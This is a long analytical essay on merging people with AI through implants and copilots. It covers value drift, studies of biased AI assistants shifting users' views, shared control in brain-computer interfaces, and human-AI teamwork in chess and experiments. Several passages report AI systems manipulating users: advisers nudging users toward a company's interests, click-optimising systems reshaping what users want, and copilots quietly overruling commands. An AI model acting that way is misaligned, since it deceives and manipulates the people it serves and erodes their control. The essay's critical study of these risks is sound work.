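After two hundred upgrades, the steady cuts would leave less than 2% of her concern, while the random changes would typically move it by about 28%.

Real upgrades would probably combine random changes with a steady loss. If each upgrade changed her concern by 2% at random and also lowered it by 0.5%, the steady loss after one upgrade would be a quarter the size of the random change, so even a careful test would probably miss it. After sixteen upgrades, the two would be about equal, at 8% each. After a hundred, the steady loss would be roughly 39%, and the random change would typically be about 20%.

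A steady push also affects a population differently from random drift. If ten thousand people drift at random, their average hardly moves, and Ruth can compare herself with friends who have drifted in other directions. If they all use an implant that pushes them slightly the same way, they move together, and she has no such friends for comparison.

She may not want to stop, either. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to commit murder by 1%. The deal looks good, because Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to charity. But he would then mind murder slightly less, so he would be more willing to take the next pill. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a limit in advance and arrange a penalty for crossing it. Ruth could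 ask a friend to keep a record of her present values and to oppose further upgrades once her values had moved too far from it.

Steady pushes aren't always bad. A good school pushes its pupils in one direction for years. So Ruth needs to know where the push on her comes from.

### What would do the pushing?

The device's maker could steer users on purpose. Erler and Müller warn that a company might program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners, even when those choices conflict with the users' ethical commitments. They suggest certification, and advisers that justify every recommendation in detail so that Ruth could check the reasoning for flaws.

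A push can also arise by accident. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of an AI that was biased toward sad. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgments more biased. The AI had learned the bias from people's answers and amplified it, without anyone intending it to.

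The AI's own aims could also change a person's values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding things its users like, but also by changing the users so that they click more predictably. An AI in Ruth's head that scored well whenever she was satisfied could succeed either by helping her get what she wants or by making her want what is easy to provide.

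Competition could push augmented people to give up their human traits even if every company and every AI meant well. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers uploaded minds that can copy and edit themselves. An upload who needs arithmetic only now and then could rent a standard module and stop maintaining her own ability, then do the same with language and later with planning. If the modules work better than the human originals, uploads who replace most of themselves will prosper. The result might be an economy that is more sophisticated than any on Earth today but has nobody in it whose welfare matters.

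In his other scenario, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Bostrom suspects that people evolved a taste for humour, music, dancing and the like partly because these displayed qualities that are hard to fake. If an employer could inspect a mind directly, or pay an auditor to do it, such displays would waste working time. Minds without these tastes would earn more and could afford to make more copies of themselves.

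Human values could become rare even if everyone kept the values they have now. Suppose that 1% of minds care only about work, and that they multiply 5% faster each year than the rest. They would be a majority within ninety-five years, even if every music lover still loved music. Bostrom thinks that preventing this might require a single world authority able to limit that kind of competition, which many people would find alarming for other reasons.

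His argument is about what could happen. So far, richer societies have given most people more time for music, despite competition between firms. But people can't yet copy themselves quickly or delete their love of music to get more work done.

### What AI already does to people's views

Experiments show that AI assistants can influence the views of people who have no implants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. For the others, the language model GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made it favour one side. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was small, about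 a fifth of a standard deviation, but even when the assistant argued against people's own view, only about 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and his team later studied more serious questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Their preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with a biased assistant, including those who accepted none of its suggestions, ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without one. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce this effect.

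Opinions about the death penalty are close to values, and two experiments from 2026 tested values more directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences, and then judged them again. Each chatbot moved people towards the principle it argued for. The two groups then differed by 0.9 standard deviations in their concern for rules and by slightly more in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations.

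Neither chatbot weakened the concern it didn't argue for. People who talked to the rule-minded one came to care more about rules, and still cared about consequences about as much as before. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so which principle each person came to weigh more heavily depended on chance, though the chatbot may have helped them notice something they used to neglect, as a good ethics teacher would. Some participants may also have been remembering arguments about the specific dilemmas, since they saw the same ones each time, but the team's second experiment found effects on people's views of public policy as well.

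In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then argued with each participant for leniency on acts they had rated above five and for strictness on acts they had rated below five. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later, and participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

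The study is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something a second time. The researchers say further checks ruled out this explanation. They also claim the effect grew over the two weeks, but their own tests found no significant difference between the two later ratings.

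In most of these experiments, researchers had told the AI to take a side. Sharma and colleagues looked at ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Another Claude model graded each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe cases for value judgments, in which users systematically handed their moral decisions to the AI. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Users asked questions like "am I wrong", the AI judged their partners or relatives, and the users rarely argued back.

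The team found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they warn that this is not reassuring, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. They did find people who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me", but someone whose values had shifted would not feel that regret.

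Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. That may only mean that people like to have someone else decide. But developers often train assistants on this kind of approval, which could steadily push users towards dependence without anyone intending it.

### From chatbots to implants

These findings apply almost directly to an implant that only reads Ruth's brain, because she would still receive the AI's answers as words, which she could show to a friend or ask another AI to argue against. The experiments may exaggerate the danger, since researchers chose strongly opinionated assistants, and outside a laboratory people also encounter opposing views from other people and sources. They may also understate it, since none of the follow-ups lasted much longer than two weeks and Ruth might use her implant for decades.

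Devices with write access to the brain differ in kind from chatbots, which can influence people only by giving them something to think about. The closest evidence comes from patients with deep brain stimulation. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after doctors treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder with a stimulator. The passion faded whenever the stimulation stopped. This is one man, and a taste in music isn't a moral value, but his taste changed without anyone persuading him.

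Brennan notes that some patients develop new traits and wonder whether these come from themselves or from the device. He expects people who seek enhancement to cope better, because they will have wanted psychological change and prepared for it. They would probably feel less alarmed, but someone who expects to change is also more likely to accept any change, including one she would have refused if someone had described it to her beforehand.

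A great advantage of stimulators is that doctors can turn them off and ask patients whether they want them back on. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported on a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

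Ruth could do something similar by having her implant switched off every year and answering the same questions about animals that she answered before the first upgrade. If her old answers came back, she would know that the new ones had depended on the device. If they didn't, she might have learned something, or the device might have permanently changed her brain. She couldn't run this test after gradual replacement, because there would be no separate device to switch off.

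## Who is in control when a brain and an AI system act together?

Ruth could keep all her values and still not be the one acting on them. Suppose she uses her implant to reach for a vial with a robotic arm, and an AI guides the arm most of the way. She gets the vial she wanted and feels that she did it herself, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency. Whether she was in control depends on what the arm would have done if she had wanted a different vial, and she can't feel that.

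### Feeling in control without being in control

In everyday life, people who feel in control of an action nearly always are, so they take the feeling as proof. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed that this feeling can easily mislead people. Volunteers stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out both arms and moved them. When the volunteers heard an instruction before each movement, they reported feeling some control over the helper's hands.

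Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested how undisclosed help from a computer affects people's sense of control. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square by pressing the left and right keys. The dot responded after a delay of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away from the square. It discarded about 42% of the students' commands on average, and only one student noticed. At the two longer delays, the students finished faster with this help and felt more in control. At the shortest delay, their ratings of control stayed the same, although the computer discarded almost a third of their commands.

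Wen and colleagues think the students inferred that they had steered the dot to the square because it got there. Luck can also make people feel more in control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably. An attempt counted as a success if the target happened to be white when the dot arrived. People felt they had controlled the dot better in the successful attempts, though the failed ones had gone almost identically.

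As long as the students wanted to reach the square, Wen's computer only removed their mistakes and so helped them do what they wanted. A student who decided to go somewhere else would have found that one of her keys had stopped working.

A brain-computer interface leaves even more room for error, because the user may have only a screen to go by and no moving limb to feel. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand, while a cap recorded their brain activity. After each attempt, the researchers asked whether they felt in control of the cursor. In the first experiment, with eight people, they said yes 84% of the time when the cursor followed their brain signals without added delay. When the cursor moved at random, regardless of their brain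 signals, they still said yes 39% of the time on average, though individuals differed widely. Their answers depended on how often the cursor went the way they were supposed to move it. Once the researchers accounted for this, how well people had produced the right brain signal explained almost nothing more.

These were beginners using a noisy device, and experienced users may be harder to fool. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) analysed data from a paralysed man who was skilled at using an implant in his motor cortex. A computer worked out which hand movement he was attempting and stimulated his muscles to produce it, while a virtual hand showed him the movement. When the researchers made both his own hand and the virtual one do the opposite, he consistently said that he hadn't generated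 the movement. When only one of the hands made the movement he attempted, his answers varied. They depended partly on his brain activity before the movement, specifically the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second earlier.

An AI that shares control would make small corrections towards something he probably wants, as Wen's computer did, rather than open his hand when he tried to close it. Small corrections are much harder to notice.

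Researchers sometimes deliberately create the illusion of control to reduce frustration or help people learn. *Mine Works Better* describes several studies that gave users credit for successes their brain signals hadn't produced, which made them feel more in control. In one study, this feedback helped people who were poor at producing the signal but made those who were good at it worse.

Help that people can see often weakens their sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people performed better when a robot did more by itself, but their sense of agency fell. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people click on targets with a mouse. The team measured the sense of agency indirectly, by how short people judged the gap between an action and its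 effect to be, because the gap seems shorter when people feel they caused the effect. Mild help left this illusion intact, but medium and strong help weakened it. So people can feel less in control even when a robot is doing what they asked, and can still feel in control when a program doesn't follow two-fifths of their instructions.

### Mixing two signals

Engineers use the term shared control when a person's signal and a machine's estimate of her goal jointly determine an action. A common method is a weighted average:

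action = (1 − a) × user's signal + a × machine's estimate of the goal

If a is 0, the machine does nothing and the user has full control. If a is 1, the machine acts alone.

Suppose there are two vials on Ruth's bench, 20 centimetres apart. The position decoded from her signal is typically off by about 4 centimetres (the standard deviation of a normal distribution), and the gripper has to come within 2 centimetres of a vial to pick it up. The machine's camera locates both vials exactly, but the machine has to infer which one she wants, and it is right 90% of the time.

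| Machine's weight (a) | How far the arm moves if Ruth aims 10 mm further to one side | Success when the guess is right | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mm | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5 mm | 68% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 2 mm | 99% | 89% |
| 1 | 0 mm | 100% | 90% |

As a rises, Ruth gets the right vial far more often, and her own signal has less effect on where the arm goes. At a = 1, her signal has no effect unless the machine used it to make its guess.

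A machine may fetch the right object without using the person's brain signals. Suppose Ruth wants the left vial nine days out of ten. A machine that took no input from her brain and always fetched the left vial would be right 90% of the time. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that Ruth is in control, because she may just be predictable.

On the tenth day she wants the right vial, but the machine predicts she wants the left one. If a, the machine's share of the blended command, is 0.5, the gripper closes halfway between the vials. If a is 0.8, it stops 4 centimetres from the left vial, and she would have to aim 80 centimetres past the right vial to reach it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If a woman in a powered wheelchair steers left around a pillar and the computer steers right, the average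 of the two commands takes her straight into the pillar.

Real systems avoid some of these failures by making many small movements and changing a as they go. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that the formula looks simple but calculating a is usually the hard part, since the right value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the machine's uncertainty. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), a rises with the robot's confidence about what the person intends. The designers capped it at 0.8 so that she would always keep some control. But if she and the robot give equally strong commands in opposite directions, the robot's command still prevails at 0.8, and she can override it only if her resistance lowers the robot's confidence.

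*BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a better rule for disagreements between person and machine. It gives the person's commands more weight when they differ from the machine's prediction, when the machine is uncertain, or when she pushes hard. This suits someone using a reliable hand controller. But if Ruth is using a brain-computer interface, a command that differs from the prediction might mean that she has changed her mind, or just that the decoder has misread her.

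### What an AI copilot adds

In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles published a test of shared control in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Four people, three without impairment and one paralysed from the waist down, each wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. An AI "copilot" inferred what they were trying to do and helped them do it. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the participants had to move a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and then use a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated spots on a table.

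All four were faster with the copilot. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed man controlled the cursor 3.9 times as well as he did alone, and the others 2.1 times as well. He couldn't complete the block task alone, but with the copilot he finished it in about six and a half minutes. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, gives his success rate with the copilot as 93%.

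This is a strong argument for letting a machine share control, because complete control of an arm is of little use if the arm can't pick anything up. If agency includes acting effectively on your aims, the copilot gave this man more agency, even though his own signal determined less of each movement.

The study had only four participants, and four blocks on a table allow few possible goals. Lee and colleagues say the system needs more work before it suits other users and places. The hard part is identifying the person's goal. Once the machine has done that, the rest of the action is often quite standard, according to an outside expert commenting for Science Media Centre España.

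A copilot that does this as accurately as possible will sometimes overrule Ruth. Suppose the decoder reads her choice of vial correctly 80% of the time, and the copilot has learned that she wants the left one on 90 days out of 100. On the 10 days when she wants the right vial, the decoder reports "right" on 8. On the 90 days when she wants the left, it wrongly reports "right" on 18. So when the copilot receives the signal "right", there is only a 31% chance (8 in 26) that she wants the right vial. To be correct as often as possible, the copilot should bring her the left one anyway.

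If the decoder's errors are independent, Ruth can change the result by signalling "right" twice. If she normally chose the left vial 99 days out of 100, she would have to signal four times. A copilot that takes a user's habits into account makes unusual choices harder, even when it is working correctly and not manipulating anyone. A better decoder would help Ruth more than a better copilot here, because the copilot could then rely on her signals.

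### Whose sentence is it?

Language models raise the same problem with words. In 2026 engineers at Rutgers University, led by Laleh Najafizadeh, reported a system called ChatBCI-Assist for people who can't speak or type. According to Shore News Network, the user wears a cap and looks at a screen with a keyboard and a list of suggested words and phrases. The rows and columns flash in turn, and the cap can detect a response that her brain produces about 300 milliseconds after the item she is concentrating on lights up. Spelling "I want water" one letter at a time can take more than a dozen selections. A language model lets her pick "Give me water" from the list instead.

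Volunteers using a newer version of the system described in *ChatBCI* (2024) copied sentences exactly nearly twice as fast as with a standard word-prediction system, and were close to three times as fast when they only had to get the meaning across. They were all healthy, and the team is still planning trials with patients who have ALS. Seven people used the earlier version, and one of their tasks was to improvise a sentence from the model's suggestions. Someone doing that may have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the result.

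A thirsty person won't care about the difference between "I want water" and "Give me water". But suppose Ruth has lost her speech and wants to tell her sister "I'm frightened about Thursday". Spelling this at five seconds a selection takes almost two and a half minutes. Picking "I'm worried" from the list takes five seconds, so she does that. Nobody forced her to, and it's roughly true, but her sister doesn't find out how frightened she is and doesn't ask about Thursday.

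When people sign birthday cards or give speeches that someone else drafted, we still treat the message as theirs, largely because they could easily have refused it. Ruth can also refuse a suggestion and keep spelling, but that takes her two minutes each time. The people in Jakesch's experiment could type freely, and a biased assistant still shifted their opinions. Someone who needs as long as Ruth does to write her own words will probably accept more suggestions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

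The Rutgers team also adapted its model with sample messages about the everyday needs of people with ALS. That makes it quick to ask for water, but a joke or a complaint about the nurse may still have to be spelled out letter by letter. This is a good tradeoff for small requests. If a doctor asks Ruth whether she wants to stop treatment and she answers by picking a phrase from a list, he should confirm her answer in some other way before relying on it.

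An AI might supply Ruth's reasons as well as her words. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) note in *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* that we usually expect people to be able to explain their choices, but that people often decide first and find the justification afterwards. An AI that learned which justifications Ruth accepts could give her a decision together with a reason she found convincing. She could then explain her choice, which is the usual test of whether she made it herself, but neither she nor anyone else could tell whether she would have chosen differently without the AI.

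### What people with implants report

Researchers have little evidence about how people experience thoughts that an AI helped to produce. The closest evidence is testimony from patients whose implants predict seizures or stimulate the brain.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. Each had received an implant that monitored brain activity and warned of likely seizures. Lyreskog and colleagues quote a woman known as Patient 6, who said the device was "like an alien at first" and later that "it became me". She also said, "With this device I found myself". She became more confident, slept better and could bake and shower safely.

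In her case the feeling was accurate, because the device showed her how likely a seizure was and she decided what to do about it, which let her do more than before. But the same six interviews include reports of severe distress, of losing control and of no longer feeling like the same person. A device that only gives information can still leave someone feeling less in charge of her life, perhaps because it keeps reminding her that she is ill.

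*How I became myself after merging with a computer* follows one participant, apparently Patient 6, through six years of interviews. She felt more capable while she had the implant. After the company behind the trial ran out of money, doctors removed the implant, and she suffered lasting trauma. The researchers argue that the removal may have violated her rights because it took away abilities that had become part of who she was.

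Reports on deep brain stimulation are just as mixed. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 people who had stimulators for Parkinson's disease. Their movement had improved greatly, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. In 2017 Sanneke de Haan and colleagues reported on 18 people who had stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some of them felt they had become more themselves.

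Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Gilbert, with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists' claims about stimulation changing people's personalities relied on very few first-hand studies and many single cases. Lyreskog and colleagues also call the evidence surprisingly weak. In Schüpbach's study, 19 of 29 patients felt strange, which is a high proportion, but feeling strange isn't the same as having a new personality, and a sudden recovery from years of illness would unsettle most people. It seems clear that some patients change, but samples this small can't show how many.

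For someone considering a merger with AI, these interviews are most useful for thinking about leaving one. They can't settle who was in control, because people who say they feel restored or estranged are reporting a feeling.

### When does a tool become part of a mind?

One reply is that Ruth's AI is part of her, so the two aren't rivals for control. Clark and Chalmers introduced the extended mind thesis in 1998 with an imaginary man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

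Otto's notebook meets the same three conditions as Theodore's moral adviser: Otto always has it with him, can look things up in it easily, and believes what he reads there without checking. Clark and Chalmers also considered a fourth condition, that the information is in the notebook because Otto accepted it at some time in the past, but they weren't sure it was necessary.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), an article in *Nature Communications*, Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that generative AI continues this. He is hopeful that it can improve human thinking, and cites evidence that players of the board game Go made more original moves after programs surpassed them. He also wants people to become much better at judging when to trust what an AI tells them.

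Suppose Ruth's AI is always available and quick to answer, and she believes it without checking. It meets the first three conditions as well as Otto's notebook does. But its maker may have trained it towards aims she doesn't share, and can update it while she sleeps. If a nurse rewrote Otto's notebook every night, he would still carry it everywhere, and he might end up at the wrong museum. His habit of believing the notebook without checking gives the nurse power over him. The conditions establish how closely he relies on the notebook, but not whose purposes it serves.

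The fourth condition would exclude much of what the AI tells Ruth, since she has never considered most of its answers. But it would also exclude many ordinary memories, which people pick up without deciding to accept them. Clark's advice to judge when to trust an AI is better protection. Following it would also make the AI less like a memory and more like a colleague, because Ruth would be checking its answers.

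A defender of the thesis can instead argue that if the AI really is part of Ruth's mind, updating it each night without her consent interferes with her mind, and is more like an unwanted operation than a change to her phone's software. That would give her a strong moral claim against the maker, but it wouldn't stop the maker from updating the AI.

Nobody can yet safely test how an AI that can alter brain activity would affect a person's thinking, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated it. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a language model stood in for the brain, and a second system read the model's internal activity and pushed it in chosen directions. Pushes that suited the task improved the model's performance, but badly chosen ones harmed it more than the good ones helped. A language model isn't a brain,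 and a system that already works well is usually easier to damage than to improve. Still, if brains respond similarly, an implant that is right as often as it is wrong would leave its user worse off.

### Keeping the user in control

Ruth needs a reliable way to overrule the machine. She can't rely on her ordinary signal, because the copilot may treat an unusual command as noise. A separate stop signal, such as clenching her jaw or blinking in a pattern, would be safer if she can still make one, and it should stop the machine no matter how confident the machine is. Researchers could test any copilot by asking users to change their minds halfway through a movement and counting how often they get their new choice. This would catch a machine that always fetches the left vial, which an ordinary success rate misses.

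The machine should also make its help visible. A light could brighten as *a* rises, and Ruth's sister could see which words Ruth spelled and which she picked from a list. Designers will be tempted to hide the help because hidden help feels better. Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved people's performance without their noticing. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends letting operators keep working the controls even when the machine doesn't fully follow them. That may be harmless for someone steering a dot, and it may keep a driver alert, but it could leave Ruth feeling in control when she isn't. Engineers who measure users' sense of control and tune the system to keep it high should also measure users' actual control.

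Even if an AI behaves well today, it is hard for Ruth to trust if her doctor or its maker can change it without telling her. ChatBCI-Assist runs its language model on the user's computer, mainly for privacy and so that it works offline. Running the model locally could also let Ruth keep the version she knows until she agrees to a new one.

Finally, Ruth should be able to disconnect without harm, which is harder to achieve than switching the device off. She could practise working without it so that her skills don't fade. Before she has surgery, the maker could guarantee support for the implant even if the company fails, which would have helped Patient 6 more than any change to the electronics. The man who couldn't move the blocks alone, though, will always lose some ability when the copilot is switched off. His doctors can promise, at most, that he won't be worse off than before he had it.

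## Would the human part still matter once AI is far more capable?

A copilot that helps a paralysed man stack blocks depends on him, because only he knows which block he wants to move. Ruth would be in a weaker position working with an AI that reads papers, plans experiments and picks problems better than she does. She might still be herself, hold all her old values and have a working stop button, but still slow the pair down.

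niplav describes how this could come about. While an AI is worse than people at most of a job, its weaknesses limit the pair. Once it passes human level in most of the skills the job needs, the person becomes the limit. She thinks more slowly, and the AI may come to use concepts so alien that something has to translate them before she can judge its work. An AI with no human attached might then outcompete the pair.

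### Five hours of Ruth

Computer engineers use a formula for this kind of problem, Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about splitting work between processors. If a share h of a job needs a person, and an AI does the rest s times faster than she would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

Suppose a study would take Ruth 100 hours on her own. Five of those hours need her judgment, and the AI does the other 95 hours of work 1,000 times faster, in just under six minutes.

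| Who does the work | Time taken | Speed compared with Ruth alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 100 hours | 1 |
| Ruth and the AI | 5 hours 6 minutes | about 20 |
| The AI and Ruth with an interface that doubles her speed | 2 hours 36 minutes | about 39 |
| The AI alone, if it can also do her part | 6 minutes | 1,000 |

Making the AI ten times faster would now save the pair only about five minutes out of five hours. The interface helps a great deal, as advocates of merging would expect, but the pair is still about 26 times slower than the AI alone. To reach even half the AI's speed, the pair would need an interface that made Ruth nearly 50 times faster.

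If the AI were only twice as fast as Ruth, the same interface would raise the pair's speed from 1.9 to 2, which the AI would also reach alone. So the interface helps most when the AI is far ahead, which is also when the pair has the least chance of keeping up with it.

Whether the human part still matters depends on whether the AI can do the work that takes Ruth five hours. If it can't, the job still needs her, and working 20 times faster is a big improvement. If it can do that work almost as well, customers have to choose between waiting until this afternoon for a study Ruth worked on and getting a slightly worse one in six minutes. People ordering a vaccine would probably wait, but people trading shares wouldn't.

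### A gain that AI progress cancels

Even if a person keeps her role, niplav thinks an interface only improves her abilities by a fixed multiple. If it makes her twice as good at supervising an AI, she is back where she started once the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI capability doubled every year, a twofold gain would last one year and a thousandfold gain about ten.

Interfaces may improve too, but to keep up they would have to improve as fast as AI for as long as AI does. If people really think at about 10 bits a second, the brain's own speed would soon become the limit. A temporary advantage could still be valuable if people had it during the few years when they most needed it. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav became somewhat more favourable to research on interfaces but remained doubtful that they could make AI safe.

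The modern idea of a partnership between humans and machines has, from the start, included the possibility that it might be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped to see brains and computers coupled "very tightly". He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. By Amdahl's law, a computer that did all of that instantly would have made him at most 6.7 times faster.

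Licklider called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines wouldn't do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership once engineers had developed it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years".

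He also described an arrangement that he refused to call symbiosis, in which designers sometimes try to automate a system completely, fail, and give people whatever jobs the machine can't do. He wrote that the people in such a system "are there more to help than to be helped". Ruth's merger could turn into this without any change to her implant if the AI kept taking over work that used to be hers.

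### What happened in chess

Chess players were working with machines better than themselves long before most other people were. In 1998, the year after the computer Deep Blue beat him, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large tournaments from 2005 to 2008 that let people use computers without restriction. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, beat both the best humans and the best machines in those events. The engines were already superhuman, but centaur players said they could tell where their own judgment was better than the engine's.

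*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces how the human's role in computer-assisted chess shifted from strategy to managing engines as the engines improved. At first the engine calculated tactics and the person supplied strategy. Kasparov then noticed that fairly weak players could do well if they were good at managing several engines. A later comparison of ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine tournaments found that traditional chess skill had become a worse predictor of who would win, while skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more.

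Then machines took over that level as well. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person in a centaur usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, until engines became so strong that this no longer made sense. Engines that work on different principles have since made it worthwhile to choose between programs again, but another program now makes the choice. Shoresh's own experiment fits this history. He simulated a team of one program that imitates human players and another that plays at superhuman strength, and found that such a team could in principle do better than either member. A network without any chess expertise learned to recognise which of the two had the advantage better than the expert did.

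The best case that the human part would still matter comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argued that a centaur (a human working with a chess engine) with a deep private library of openings was still the strongest player in the world. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* says that people, for example, search opening books for mistakes that engines don't easily spot, then steer opponents into them. The commenter admits that this takes a great deal of time.

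In correspondence chess played with engines, whatever people add now rarely wins games. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner finished three points ahead of the field in the fifth world championship. But the final that began in 2022 had, by one count, 126 draws and no decisive games. This suggests that no finalist contributed enough to beat another, though it doesn't prove that people contribute nothing, since two very strong sides may draw regardless of who is helping them.

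Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that when a machine's choice is already better than a person's, she has far more chances to spoil it than to improve it. This applies beyond chess. But the rules of chess define winning, while Ruth has to decide whether a cheap vaccine that protects most children is better than an expensive one that protects nearly all of them. An engine's playing strength is little evidence about who should make that decision.

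### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Outside chess, researchers have compared people, AI systems and pairs on hundreds of tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Two of their examples, which used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants, show the pattern:

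| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but with the hotel reviews, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, when the person was stronger, pairs beat the person alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, they fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Overall, pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that this overall loss disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

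Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 when the researchers excluded unusual results. Pairs did better when each partner handled a different part of the job, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test because many other features of the experiments also varied.

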